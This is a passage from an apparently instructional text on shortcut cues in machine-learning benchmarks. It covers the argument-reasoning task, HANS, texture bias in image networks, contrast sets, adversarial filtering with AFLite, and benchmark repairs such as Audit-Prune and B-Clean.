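In the real dataset, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61. On the test items alone, they are 0.77 and 0.52, which gives an expected accuracy of about 52%. "Not" therefore can't explain BERT's 77% accuracy by itself. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did.

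Niven and Kao also tested BERT on partial inputs. Its best run scored 71% with only the warrants, 75% with the warrants and reason, and 73% with the warrants and claim. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explain the whole 77%. This sum is not very convincing because it uses only the best runs, and the median run did worse with the reason added than with the warrants alone (57.4% compared with 67.5%). Some of the gain could also have come from real use of the reason.

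Their counterexamples are better evidence. The task's designers wrote each wrong warrant so that, together with the reason, it supports the opposite claim. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant becomes "All other search engines redirect to Google". Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every item, with the opposite claim and the right and wrong warrants swapped, so every word appears equally often in right and wrong warrants. In the small example, picking "not" succeeds on 4 of the 6 original items and 2 of the 6 mirrored ones, so its productivity falls to 0.5. A model that considers only the warrants makes the same choice in both copies and gets one of them right.

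After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored set, and its best run scored 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result more directly shows that BERT's choice hardly depended on whether the item asserted or denied the claim. Unfamiliar wording probably doesn't explain the score, because most of the negated claims appeared elsewhere in the dataset. The human scores come from the original items, so they don't show how people would do on the mirrored ones.

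*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) had already hinted at the problem. It reports that neural models did no better than guessing when opposite claims were added to their training data, and concludes that words and phrases alone cannot solve the task. That may be true of the doubled data, but BERT later scored 71% on the original test using only the warrants.

### HANS and the word-overlap rule

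A model that uses cue words scores 50% on the mirrored arguments, the same as a model that guesses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS, a natural language inference test that can distinguish the two. They suspected that models answer "entailment" according to three rules about the overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

| Rule | Answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
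|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

MultiNLI, the collection they used to train their models, encourages a model to learn these rules. Its training set has 2,158 items that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut that treats negation as a sign of contradiction.

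McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 HANS items from templates. The shortcut rules give the right answer on half of them. All four models they tested, including BERT, did well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". When it was not, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. A single average over both halves would have been close to 50%, so the models would have seemed to be guessing.

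BERT scored 0% on items that swap subject and object, like the example with the doctors and the lawyer, but 39% on items such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor".

### One object's shape with another's texture

A researcher can edit a photograph so that two cues that normally agree point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, did this with software that repaints one picture in the style of another. One of their images has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. An answer of "cat" suggests that the viewer relied on shape, while "elephant" suggests texture.

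Geirhos and colleagues had first tried removing texture, by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but the networks had trained on photographs and may have failed because such images were unfamiliar. The combined images avoid some of this problem because they still contain plenty of texture. The researchers also used only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised before they were combined.

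The experiment used 1,280 combined images from 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and stated that there was no right answer.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
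| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

Texture is part of how an animal looks, so it is a shortcut only if the designers say their benchmark measures shape recognition. Texture is often enough to classify ImageNet images. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The same kind of network scored only 10% on the repainted images.

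After training on the repainted images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time, so its preference for texture came largely from the original training images rather than a built-in limit. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

The percentages also depend on how the images are made. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) argues that the combined images contain more texture than shape because the texture also fills the background. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as the background was gradually changed from white back to the texture. This makes 22% a poor estimate of how much the network relies on shape in ordinary photographs. The extra texture does not explain why people and networks differed so much on the same images.

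### Small edits and scoring in groups

The design of Niven and Kao's task let them mirror items automatically, but for most benchmarks people have to make the changes. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed *contrast sets*, which a dataset's designers create by slightly editing existing test items, usually so that the right answer changes. Shortly before, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had introduced *counterfactual rewriting*, in which crowd workers edit a text just enough to reverse its label. They might change "a gripping horror film" to "a tedious horror film" in a review. A model that has learned that reviews mentioning horror tend to be negative gets the first version wrong. Researchers can use the rewritten texts for training as well as testing.

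A small edit leaves most of an item unchanged, including its length, topic and style, so a model that relies on one of those properties gives the same answer to the original and edited versions. Giving credit only when both answers are right exposes this reliance. The table shows the expected scores when each version has two options and the right answers differ.

| Solver | Score per item | Score per pair |
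|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives the same answer to both versions | 50% | 0% |
| Gets 90% right, with independent errors | 90% | 81% |

NaturalBench, a 2024 collection of questions about photographs, extends this to groups of four image-question pairs. Each group combines two images with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. A model that ignores the images can get only half the answers right, so it never gets all four right in a group. Random guessing on two-option questions gets all four right in one group in 16, or about 6%.

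The score per item limits the score per pair. If a model gets a share *a* of the items right, and *a* is at least one half, it gets both versions right in at least 2*a* − 1 of the pairs and at most *a*. BERT's best score of 53% on the mirrored arguments could therefore mean that it got both versions right in anywhere from 7% to 53% of the pairs. The pair score can't be calculated from the average, so designers have to report it separately.

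### Familiar pictures with something changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things to test whether models examine an image or recall what such an image usually contains. For example, they added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, then asked models to count the legs, stripes or rows. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05%, and about three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version.

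The models did worst on animals with an extra leg, with 2.12% accuracy. The overall average also includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which random guessing would score about 50%. The average for the other six kinds of picture is about 11%.

The illusions also show why the two versions need separate scores. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal. Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the circles actually differ in size. Across six illusions, GPT-4.1 was right on 92% of the originals and 5% of the altered versions. It gave the textbook answer almost every time, but its average of 49% could be mistaken for guessing.

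Newer models have improved on this test, though unevenly. GPT-5 averaged 30.72%, mostly because it scored 84.72% on counting chess pieces, but it scored 4.76% on animal legs. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles model scores, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first in October 2026 with 83.6%. The listing is second-hand and the test conditions may differ from those of Vo and colleagues, but it suggests that the best models now score well above the 17% they reported.

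A newer test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), uses 554 matched pairs of generated pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. It keeps most counts small so that models will rarely fail just because there is a lot to count. Across 16 models, average accuracy on four-option questions was 91.6% for the normal pictures and 49.5% for the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, got 64.6% of the altered ones right.

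The average over both kinds of picture is about 71%, but by the same reasoning as for the mirrored arguments, the models must have got both pictures right in only 41% to 49.5% of pairs. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for these results. Switching it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points on average. The researchers did not report this comparison for the two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which might gain more.

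### Other explanations for a low score

A model may fail on counterexamples because they are unfamiliar, whether or not it relies on the shortcut. The control is a set of equally unfamiliar items on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Half of the items in HANS serve this purpose. They come from similar templates but have "entailment" as the correct answer, and the models got nearly all of them right. To avoid unfamiliar words, McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MultiNLI.

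The altered pictures have a weaker control. The normal rabbits in CounterCount came from the same image generator but did not go through a second round of editing, which could itself confuse a model. Editing pictures without changing the number of ears would test this. The pattern of errors is some evidence against this explanation. On the altered pictures, 77% of the wrong answers gave the usual count, compared with about a third expected if models had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

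Researchers can check for wrong or ambiguous labels by having people answer the items independently, without seeing the labels. For CounterCount, 25 people viewed each picture for a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures. This is good evidence that the labels are sound, but weaker evidence of how well one person would do, because a majority vote hides individual mistakes.

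Models may fail counterexamples because the items are hard for people too. To rule this out, researchers need individual people's scores on the same items, broken down by type. On HANS, 95 crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. Crowd workers in another study had scored 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowd workers did about equally well on HANS whether the answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone would not explain why the models were almost always right on one half and almost always wrong on the other.

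People's accuracy also depends on how long they see an item. When Vo and colleagues showed people the animals with extra legs, accuracy was 50% after a fifth of a second and 93.75% after two seconds. At the shortest viewing time, about a third of answers gave the usual number of legs, which is the same mistake the models make.

A model that cannot count will miscount the legs of a five-legged dog even if it ignores what it knows about dogs. A control task should need the same skill but have no familiar answer. Vo and colleagues asked a small open model to tell four plain rectangles from five, and it was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On dogs and other mammals with four or five legs, it was right 49.7% of the time and called almost every five-legged animal four-legged. The model was therefore both poor at counting and biased towards the usual number.

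The output of the model's vision component contained the information needed to tell four legs from five, since a simple classifier trained on that output was right 95% of the time. However, the classifier had trained on thousands of labelled examples of exactly this task, so its success does not mean the full model could have used the information without similar training.

The effect of hints suggests the same mixture of causes. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini two labelled examples and warned it that the animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but only 8% were correct, so most were wrong in some other way. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%.

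**A gap in the training data.** A model may be able to learn the right rule but never have needed it. Nelson Liu, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith proposed a test for this in 2019, *inoculation by fine-tuning*. The researcher trains the model a little further on a small number of counterexample items, then tests it on new counterexamples and on the original benchmark. There are three main outcomes:

- If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked such items.
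- If it still fails on the counterexamples, it probably has a deeper weakness that a few examples cannot fix.
- If it improves on the counterexamples but gets worse on the original benchmark, the two sets may conflict, for instance because they follow different labelling conventions.

McCoy and colleagues ran a similar experiment with many more added examples. They added 30,000 new HANS-style items to MultiNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI was almost unchanged (84.4% compared with 84.1%). BERT could therefore learn to avoid the overlap rules, but training on MultiNLI alone had not been enough to teach it to. The exception was a model that ignores word order. It still failed on items where word order mattered, and its MultiNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

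Extra training has helped less with altered animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on the other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. The drawings look quite different from the test pictures, so this is a harder test than inoculation, which trains on examples from the counterexample set itself.

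Unlike the other explanations, a gap in the training data is compatible with a shortcut. If fine-tuning repairs a model, the shortcut was avoidable, but the original model was still using it, and its benchmark score overstated its ability.

### What a pass rules out

A model that passes a counterexample set is not following the shortcut the set was built to catch, at least on items of that kind, but it may be following another. In Vo and colleagues' animal pictures, every altered bird has three legs and every altered mammal has five, so a model that always answered "the usual number plus one" would score 100% on these pictures without counting. Including normal pictures would expose this rule, and so would removing legs from some animals. CounterCount pairs every altered picture with a normal one and includes removals as well as additions. Removals were harder for models, which gave the usual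 count for about two thirds of them, compared with 22% to 36% of additions.

Training on counterexamples can also teach a new shortcut. McCoy and colleagues repeated their retraining experiment with some types of item held back. In one run, BERT was trained on many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow from them, but none whose hypotheses did. It then scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses did follow, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailment". Similarly, Niven and Kao found that models trained on negated claims did better than chance on their mirrored test, which they attributed to new cues in how claims and warrants were combined.

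Some of what a model learns from counterexamples carries over to other kinds of sentences. The BERT model trained on all the HANS-style items also improved on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, which used different vocabulary and grammar. The improvement was dramatic for short sentences but modest for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so the gain was largest on items similar in length to the training data.

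## Building and repairing datasets against a model

Designers can use a counterexample set to test for a shortcut, but they can also repair the original benchmark. If they know which cue gives the answers away, they can balance the dataset by adding or regenerating items until the cue no longer predicts the answer. If they don't know the cue, they can choose a model and remove or replace the items it can predict, which is called *adversarial filtering*, or have people write new items that the model gets wrong.

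### Balancing a known cue

In the first version of VQA, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". In 2017, Yash Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to weaken such patterns. They gave crowd workers a photograph with a question and its answer, along with 24 similar photographs. The workers picked one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, "Who is wearing glasses?" might go with photographs of a man in glasses and a woman in glasses.

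A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer for both photographs in a pair, so it gets at most one right. The best model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the original data scored about 60% on the original questions and 54% on the balanced ones. Some answers remained more common than others because workers could not always find a suitable photograph.

In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. The software made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are then large, most are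 black and most are triangles, so combining the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer. Sheng Hu and colleagues found that networks shown only the options, without the grid, did far better than the one in eight expected from guessing.

I-RAVEN, a repaired version of RAVEN, builds the answer options by doubling. The software starts with the correct answer, such as a large black triangle, and adds a small black one. It copies both in grey, which makes four options, and then copies all four as squares, which makes eight. Half the options are large, half are black and half are triangles, so counting attributes no longer helps to identify the answer. The accuracy of networks shown only the options fell to roughly chance.

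Hu and colleagues knew how the artefact arose and could regenerate every answer option, but when thousands of people write the items, designers rarely know all the cues and cannot rewrite them all.

### Removing predictable items

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 expert-written problems about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The sentences are paired so that a model that ignores the changed word gets only one of them right. By 2019, language models scored around 90% on a variant of the challenge.

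Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the models were using artefacts, and had crowd workers write about 38,000 new pairs. Other workers checked the sentences, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 passed. The researchers then filtered them with a procedure they called AFLite:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of the items and discarded those items. They used the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a fixed list of numbers.
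2. They picked 10,000 items at random and trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, to predict the right option. The classifier then predicted the answers to all the other items. They did this 64 times with different random selections.
3. For each item, they calculated the share of these held-out predictions that were correct.
4. They removed the 500 items with the highest shares, as long as each share was at least 0.75.
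5. They repeated the process on the remaining items until fewer than 500 reached the threshold.

In the first round, each item would be held out about 50 times. The table shows how the rule would treat five invented items if it could remove only two per round.

| Item | Correct held-out predictions | Share | Outcome of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 of 50 | 0.98 | Removed |
| B | 46 of 50 | 0.92 | Removed |
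| C | 40 of 50 | 0.80 | Stays for now, because of the limit |
| D | 26 of 50 | 0.52 | Stays |
| E | 9 of 50 | 0.18 | Stays |

In the next round, new classifiers train without A and B. If C was predictable only because it resembled them, its share may fall below 0.75, in which case it stays in the dataset. The limit also prevents the filter from creating a new artefact by removing too many similar items at once. If a cue appears in ten items and points to the right answer in eight, removing all eight together would leave two items in which the cue always points to the wrong answer.

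Item E stays because AFLite removes only items that the classifiers get right. Item E may be a useful counterexample to a shortcut, or it may be mislabelled.

AFLite left 12,282 items. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for the majority vote of three crowd workers. Given only the words around the blank to be filled, it scored 50.0%. Filtering also reduced the distance between items with different answers in RoBERTa's embeddings from 2.53 to 0.12, whereas removing items at random reduced it only to 2.51. AFLite used those same embeddings to choose which items to remove, so the reduction is weak evidence about the cues that another model might find.

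Some of the removed items may have been sound. In one, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. Sakaguchi and colleagues regard the match between "loved" and "exciting" as a pattern specific to the dataset, but a person would probably make the same connection.

The training results also suggest that AFLite removed useful items. RoBERTa scored 74.7% on the filtered test after training on 10,234 items from the unfiltered collection, about three quarters of which AFLite had rejected. It did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 items in the filtered training set. If RoBERTa had learned only shortcuts from the rejected items, they should have helped little on a test without those shortcuts. Either many of the rejected items were simply easy, or the filtered test still contains shortcuts that a linear classifier cannot detect.

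Filtering also removed one item from many of the twin pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining items have lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. Those items no longer have the balance that the format was designed to provide. By 2022, one model had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 when given only a few examples.

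*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. The team used it to filter SNLI's 550,000 training items down to 182,000, trained RoBERTa on those, and tested it on HANS, the set built to catch the word-overlap rules. On items whose hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but does not follow from it, RoBERTa scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random subset as large as the filtered one. HANS played no part in the filtering, so AFLite seems to have removed many items that encouraged the overlap rule.

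### Replacing the wrong options

In a multiple-choice benchmark, designers can keep every question and replace its wrong options. *SWAG* (2018) introduced this method with 113,000 questions about what happens next in a scene. In an example from *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019), a woman on stage sits down at a piano. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

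The correct endings came from video captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Generated text often differs in style from human text, so the designers trained several classifiers to tell the two apart. They then replaced the generated endings that were easiest to detect with new ones and repeated the process.

The best model at SWAG's release in August 2018 scored below 60%, compared with about 88% for people. BERT appeared two months later and scored 86%. The follow-up paper, *HellaSwag* (2019), reports that BERT scored about 87% on SWAG with the context and 75% with only the endings. After correcting for guessing, BERT kept about four fifths of its score without the context. The right and wrong endings must still have differed in ways that the original committee missed.

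The same team then built HellaSwag, using a stronger language model to write the endings and BERT to filter them. BERT scored below 48%, while people scored above 95%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in 2023. Newer models can probably also detect differences in style that BERT could not, which may be one reason Song and Park's models did so well on HellaSwag with the questions masked.

Sakaguchi and colleagues deleted items partly because deletion adds no machine-written text, although it cannot fix an item.

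### Asking people to fool a model

Unlike a filter, which can only select from existing items, people can look for new weaknesses in a model. To create Adversarial NLI, the designers gave each writer a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction". The writer came up with a hypothesis to fit the label and immediately saw the model's answer. If the model was wrong, other people checked that the writer's label was right before the item could enter the test set. After each round, the designers trained a stronger model, partly on the new items, and writers tried to fool that one. The model was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two.

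In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues described Dynabench, a website that runs this kind of collection continuously. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. When a model performs very well on one round of items, writers start another round against a better model.

The checks matter because selecting items that a model seems to get wrong also selects mislabelled items. Suppose writers mislabel 2% of their items and the model answers 90% of all items correctly. The model fails 10% of the well-labelled items, which is 9.8% of the total. It also appears to fail when it correctly answers a mislabelled item, which adds 1.8%. About 16% of the items that seem to fool the model are therefore mislabelled, about eight times the original rate.

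ImageNet-A applies the same idea to photographs. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected web images of 200 ImageNet classes, discarded those that ResNet-50, a standard network, classified correctly, and kept 7,500 unedited photographs. Le Bras and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network, scored 84.4% on ordinary ImageNet and 20.6% on ImageNet-A.

In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues compared ResNet-101 with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1% and ResNet-101 scored 2.7%. This gap probably exaggerates the difference, because the ImageNet-A images were chosen because ResNet-50, a model similar to ResNet-101, misclassified them. But CLIP also led by 60.2% to 25.2% on a set of sketches that were not chosen this way, so a large part of its advantage was real.

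### Two recent repairs and their controls

Brown and colleagues repaired VSI-Bench, the test of spatial reasoning from video, with filters written by hand for each type of question. One filter removes questions about an object's size if the answer is close to the average for that kind of object. Together, they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. Removing items changes a benchmark's scores even if the items were sound, so Brown and colleagues compared their repair with removing the same number of questions at random.

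They tested a video model that they had trained on similar questions.

| Questions | Without video | With video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of VSI-Bench | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 32.0 | 48.7 | 16.7 |
| Same number removed at random (average) | – | – | 12.4 |

The score without video had to fall, because the filters targeted questions that a model could answer without watching. The wider difference between scores with and without video is more informative, since random removal did not produce it. For Cambrian-S, another video model, the difference rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points after filtering, but only to 19.4 after random removal. It changed much less for the other five models, by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. Those models scored lower without video before filtering, so they had probably learned fewer of the patterns that the filters removed.

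An automated version of the filters gave differences of 14.1 to 14.7 at the same removal rate, so hand-written rules worked better here. The choice of probe also affected which questions were picked for removal. A language model picked 200 and a simpler statistical method picked 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected for random lists of those lengths.

VSI-Bench-Debiased also has a different mix of questions, because the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore offer it as a separate test rather than a replacement. They did not rerun their Test-set Stress-Test on it, so they don't know how much a newly trained probe could still learn.

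Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, repaired TruthfulQA, whose questions invite people to repeat common misconceptions. The current version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. They trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations, which was the most useful. The classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

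HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, has a stronger artefact. Its made-up answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA and inherited the problem.

The cleaning method, Audit-Prune, scores each pair of answers by how strongly it supports the classifier's rule. If true answers usually contain more negations than false ones, a pair whose true answer begins with "No" gets a high score, while a pair in which only the false answer contains a negation gets no points for that feature. The method removes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is 0.53 or lower. It then puts back any pair whose return does not push the AUC above that limit.

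Audit-Prune left 476 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528. For the same number of pairs, the AUC was 0.603 with AFLite and 0.715 with random selection. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it worked directly to reduce AUC, the measure the researchers used to judge all three methods.

In a separate, more convincing test, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers have the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. They trained nine truth classifiers, built on existing language models, on either the full or the cleaned data. Five did significantly better on the new pairs after training on the cleaned data. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On another 131 pairs, which the language model was told to write naturally, the cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

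### How much did B-Clean remove by luck?

Asadi and colleagues proposed a simpler repair, B-Clean, alongside their Mirage study. It removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, then compares the models on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues attribute these rates to leaked questions, statistical patterns and other ways of answering without the image.

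B-Clean would also discard around half of a benchmark that had no shortcuts, because at least one of three independent guessers would be right by luck on about 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones.

A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Let *r* be the share of questions removed, *g* the share that three guessers would remove, and *u* the share that at least one model can answer from the text. If the models guess at random on all the other questions, then

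*r* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*g*, so *u* = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

| Benchmark | Removed | Answerable from the text | Removed by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (five options) | 77% | 55% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (five options) | 74% | 50% | 24% |
| MMMU-Pro (four options) | 75% | 41% | 34% |

On these assumptions, luck accounts for about 30% to 45% of the removals. The rest is still a large share of each benchmark, and includes questions that the models answered from general knowledge or memory as well as those with artefacts.

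The models probably do not simply know some answers and guess the rest at random. They may rule out two options and guess among the other three, which would make lucky correct answers more common, while refusing to answer would make them rarer.

When the three models answered MicroVQA without the images, at least one was right on 77% of the questions, close to the 79% expected if their successes had been unrelated. Questions that clearly gave away their answers would have produced more overlap. The models may often have narrowed down the options and then guessed, so luck may have removed more questions than the table suggests. The successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where unrelated successes would have removed 82% and 85% of the questions.

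Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. With images, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on what was left of MicroVQA, where guessing would give 20%. But B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on them, even if it had scored 45% on the full benchmark.

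Asadi and colleagues also report that cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, but after cleaning they were only one or two points apart on about 500 questions, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The method also removes more questions as more models take part. Ten models guessing at random among five options would together remove 89% of the questions. To reduce the effect of luck, an auditor could ask each question three times, reordering the options, and remove it only if a model is right every time. A model guessing at random would be right all three times on 0.8% of five-option questions. But a model may repeat the same unfounded guess, so repetition would not remove luck completely.

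### Whether filtered tests are fair and valid

Filtering a dataset with a model may put that model at a disadvantage. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 different models. Stronger models produced harder test sets, and the choice of filtering model could change how the tested models ranked. On Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, a reading test built in a similar way, the model that the writers had tried to fool lost more performance than the others.

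Le Bras and colleagues found a similar effect on SNLI. Each row gives accuracy after AFLite filtered the data using features from a different model.

| Filtering model | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM (an older model) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points on the set filtered with BERT and by 5.6 points on the set filtered with RoBERTa. The order stayed the same, but the size of the gap depended on which model was used for filtering. If two models are close, that choice could change which one ranks higher.

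People's scores also fell by up to 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items along with those that contain artefacts. Phang and colleagues found that the method keeps too many items on which annotators disagreed. A model can then lose points for choosing a reasonable answer that only a minority of annotators chose.

In 2021, George Dahl and Samuel Bowman, one of Phang's co-authors, argued more generally that making a benchmark harder does not make it a better measure of the ability it is meant to test. If the filtering model handles some part of the task well, filtering can remove that part almost entirely. For example, filtering an arithmetic test with a model that can add but not multiply would leave mostly multiplication problems. A new model that multiplies well but cannot add would then get a high score.

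Designers can reasonably defend filtering on the grounds that a test on which every model scores 95% cannot show which is better, and that items full of artefacts make all of them look more able than they are. The improvement on HANS also shows that filtering can do more than make a dataset harder. Reporting scores on both the full and filtered sets would partly meet Bowman and Dahl's objection, because the full set would still include the parts of the task that the filter removed.

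### Should any single feature predict the answer?

Balancing and filtering both assume that designers can tell an artefact from a legitimate clue. In 2021, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed that in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature, such as one word, should make any answer more likely than the others. They argued that context can always reverse what a word suggests. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a film can also be "anything but amazing". They therefore count any link between one word and the label as an artefact, because a model should have to read the whole sentence.

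The rule leads to a simple test. Suppose a word appears in *n* items, a share *p* of them has a particular label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if all labels are equally likely. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

In an inference dataset with three labels, *p*₀ is 1/3. If a word appears in 400 hypotheses and 45% of them are contradictions, *z* is about 4.9, far more than chance would produce. If it appears in only 40, the same 45% gives a *z* of about 1.6, which could easily be chance. A large enough dataset will therefore reveal even tiny imbalances.

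Jacob Eisenstein replied in 2022 that one cannot tell from a correlation whether a feature matters to the answer. In a collection of film reviews, "horror" may correlate with negative labels even though replacing it with "comedy" would not change whether a review is positive. "Not" may appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, yet adding it to a sentence can reverse the label. Gardner's test would miss "not" and flag both "horror" and "amazing", though "amazing" does affect the meaning. Eisenstein argued that almost every word in real text correlates with the label to some extent, so designers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are dangerous.

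Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky also argued the same year that balancing single words is not enough, because combinations of words can still predict the answer and stronger models will find them. But they thought balancing every combination would go too far, because it would also remove real knowledge about the world. For example, a trophy is usually smaller than a house, and a dataset in which it is larger half the time would not teach a model this. They suggested giving models more context, allowing them to decline to answer and relying less on training with large datasets.

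Removing real knowledge is a greater problem in training data than in test data, since a model is not supposed to learn from a test. For a test, the main problem is that the remaining items may no longer represent the task. TruthfulQA is a difficult case because its questions invite misconceptions, so the true answer often has to deny something. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate there. Under Gardner's rule, they were right to make negation less predictive of the correct answer, because a model could otherwise score well by preferring answers that contain "no". But a test of resistance to misconceptions also needs many cases where "no" is the right answer.

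## Checking that people can solve the tasks

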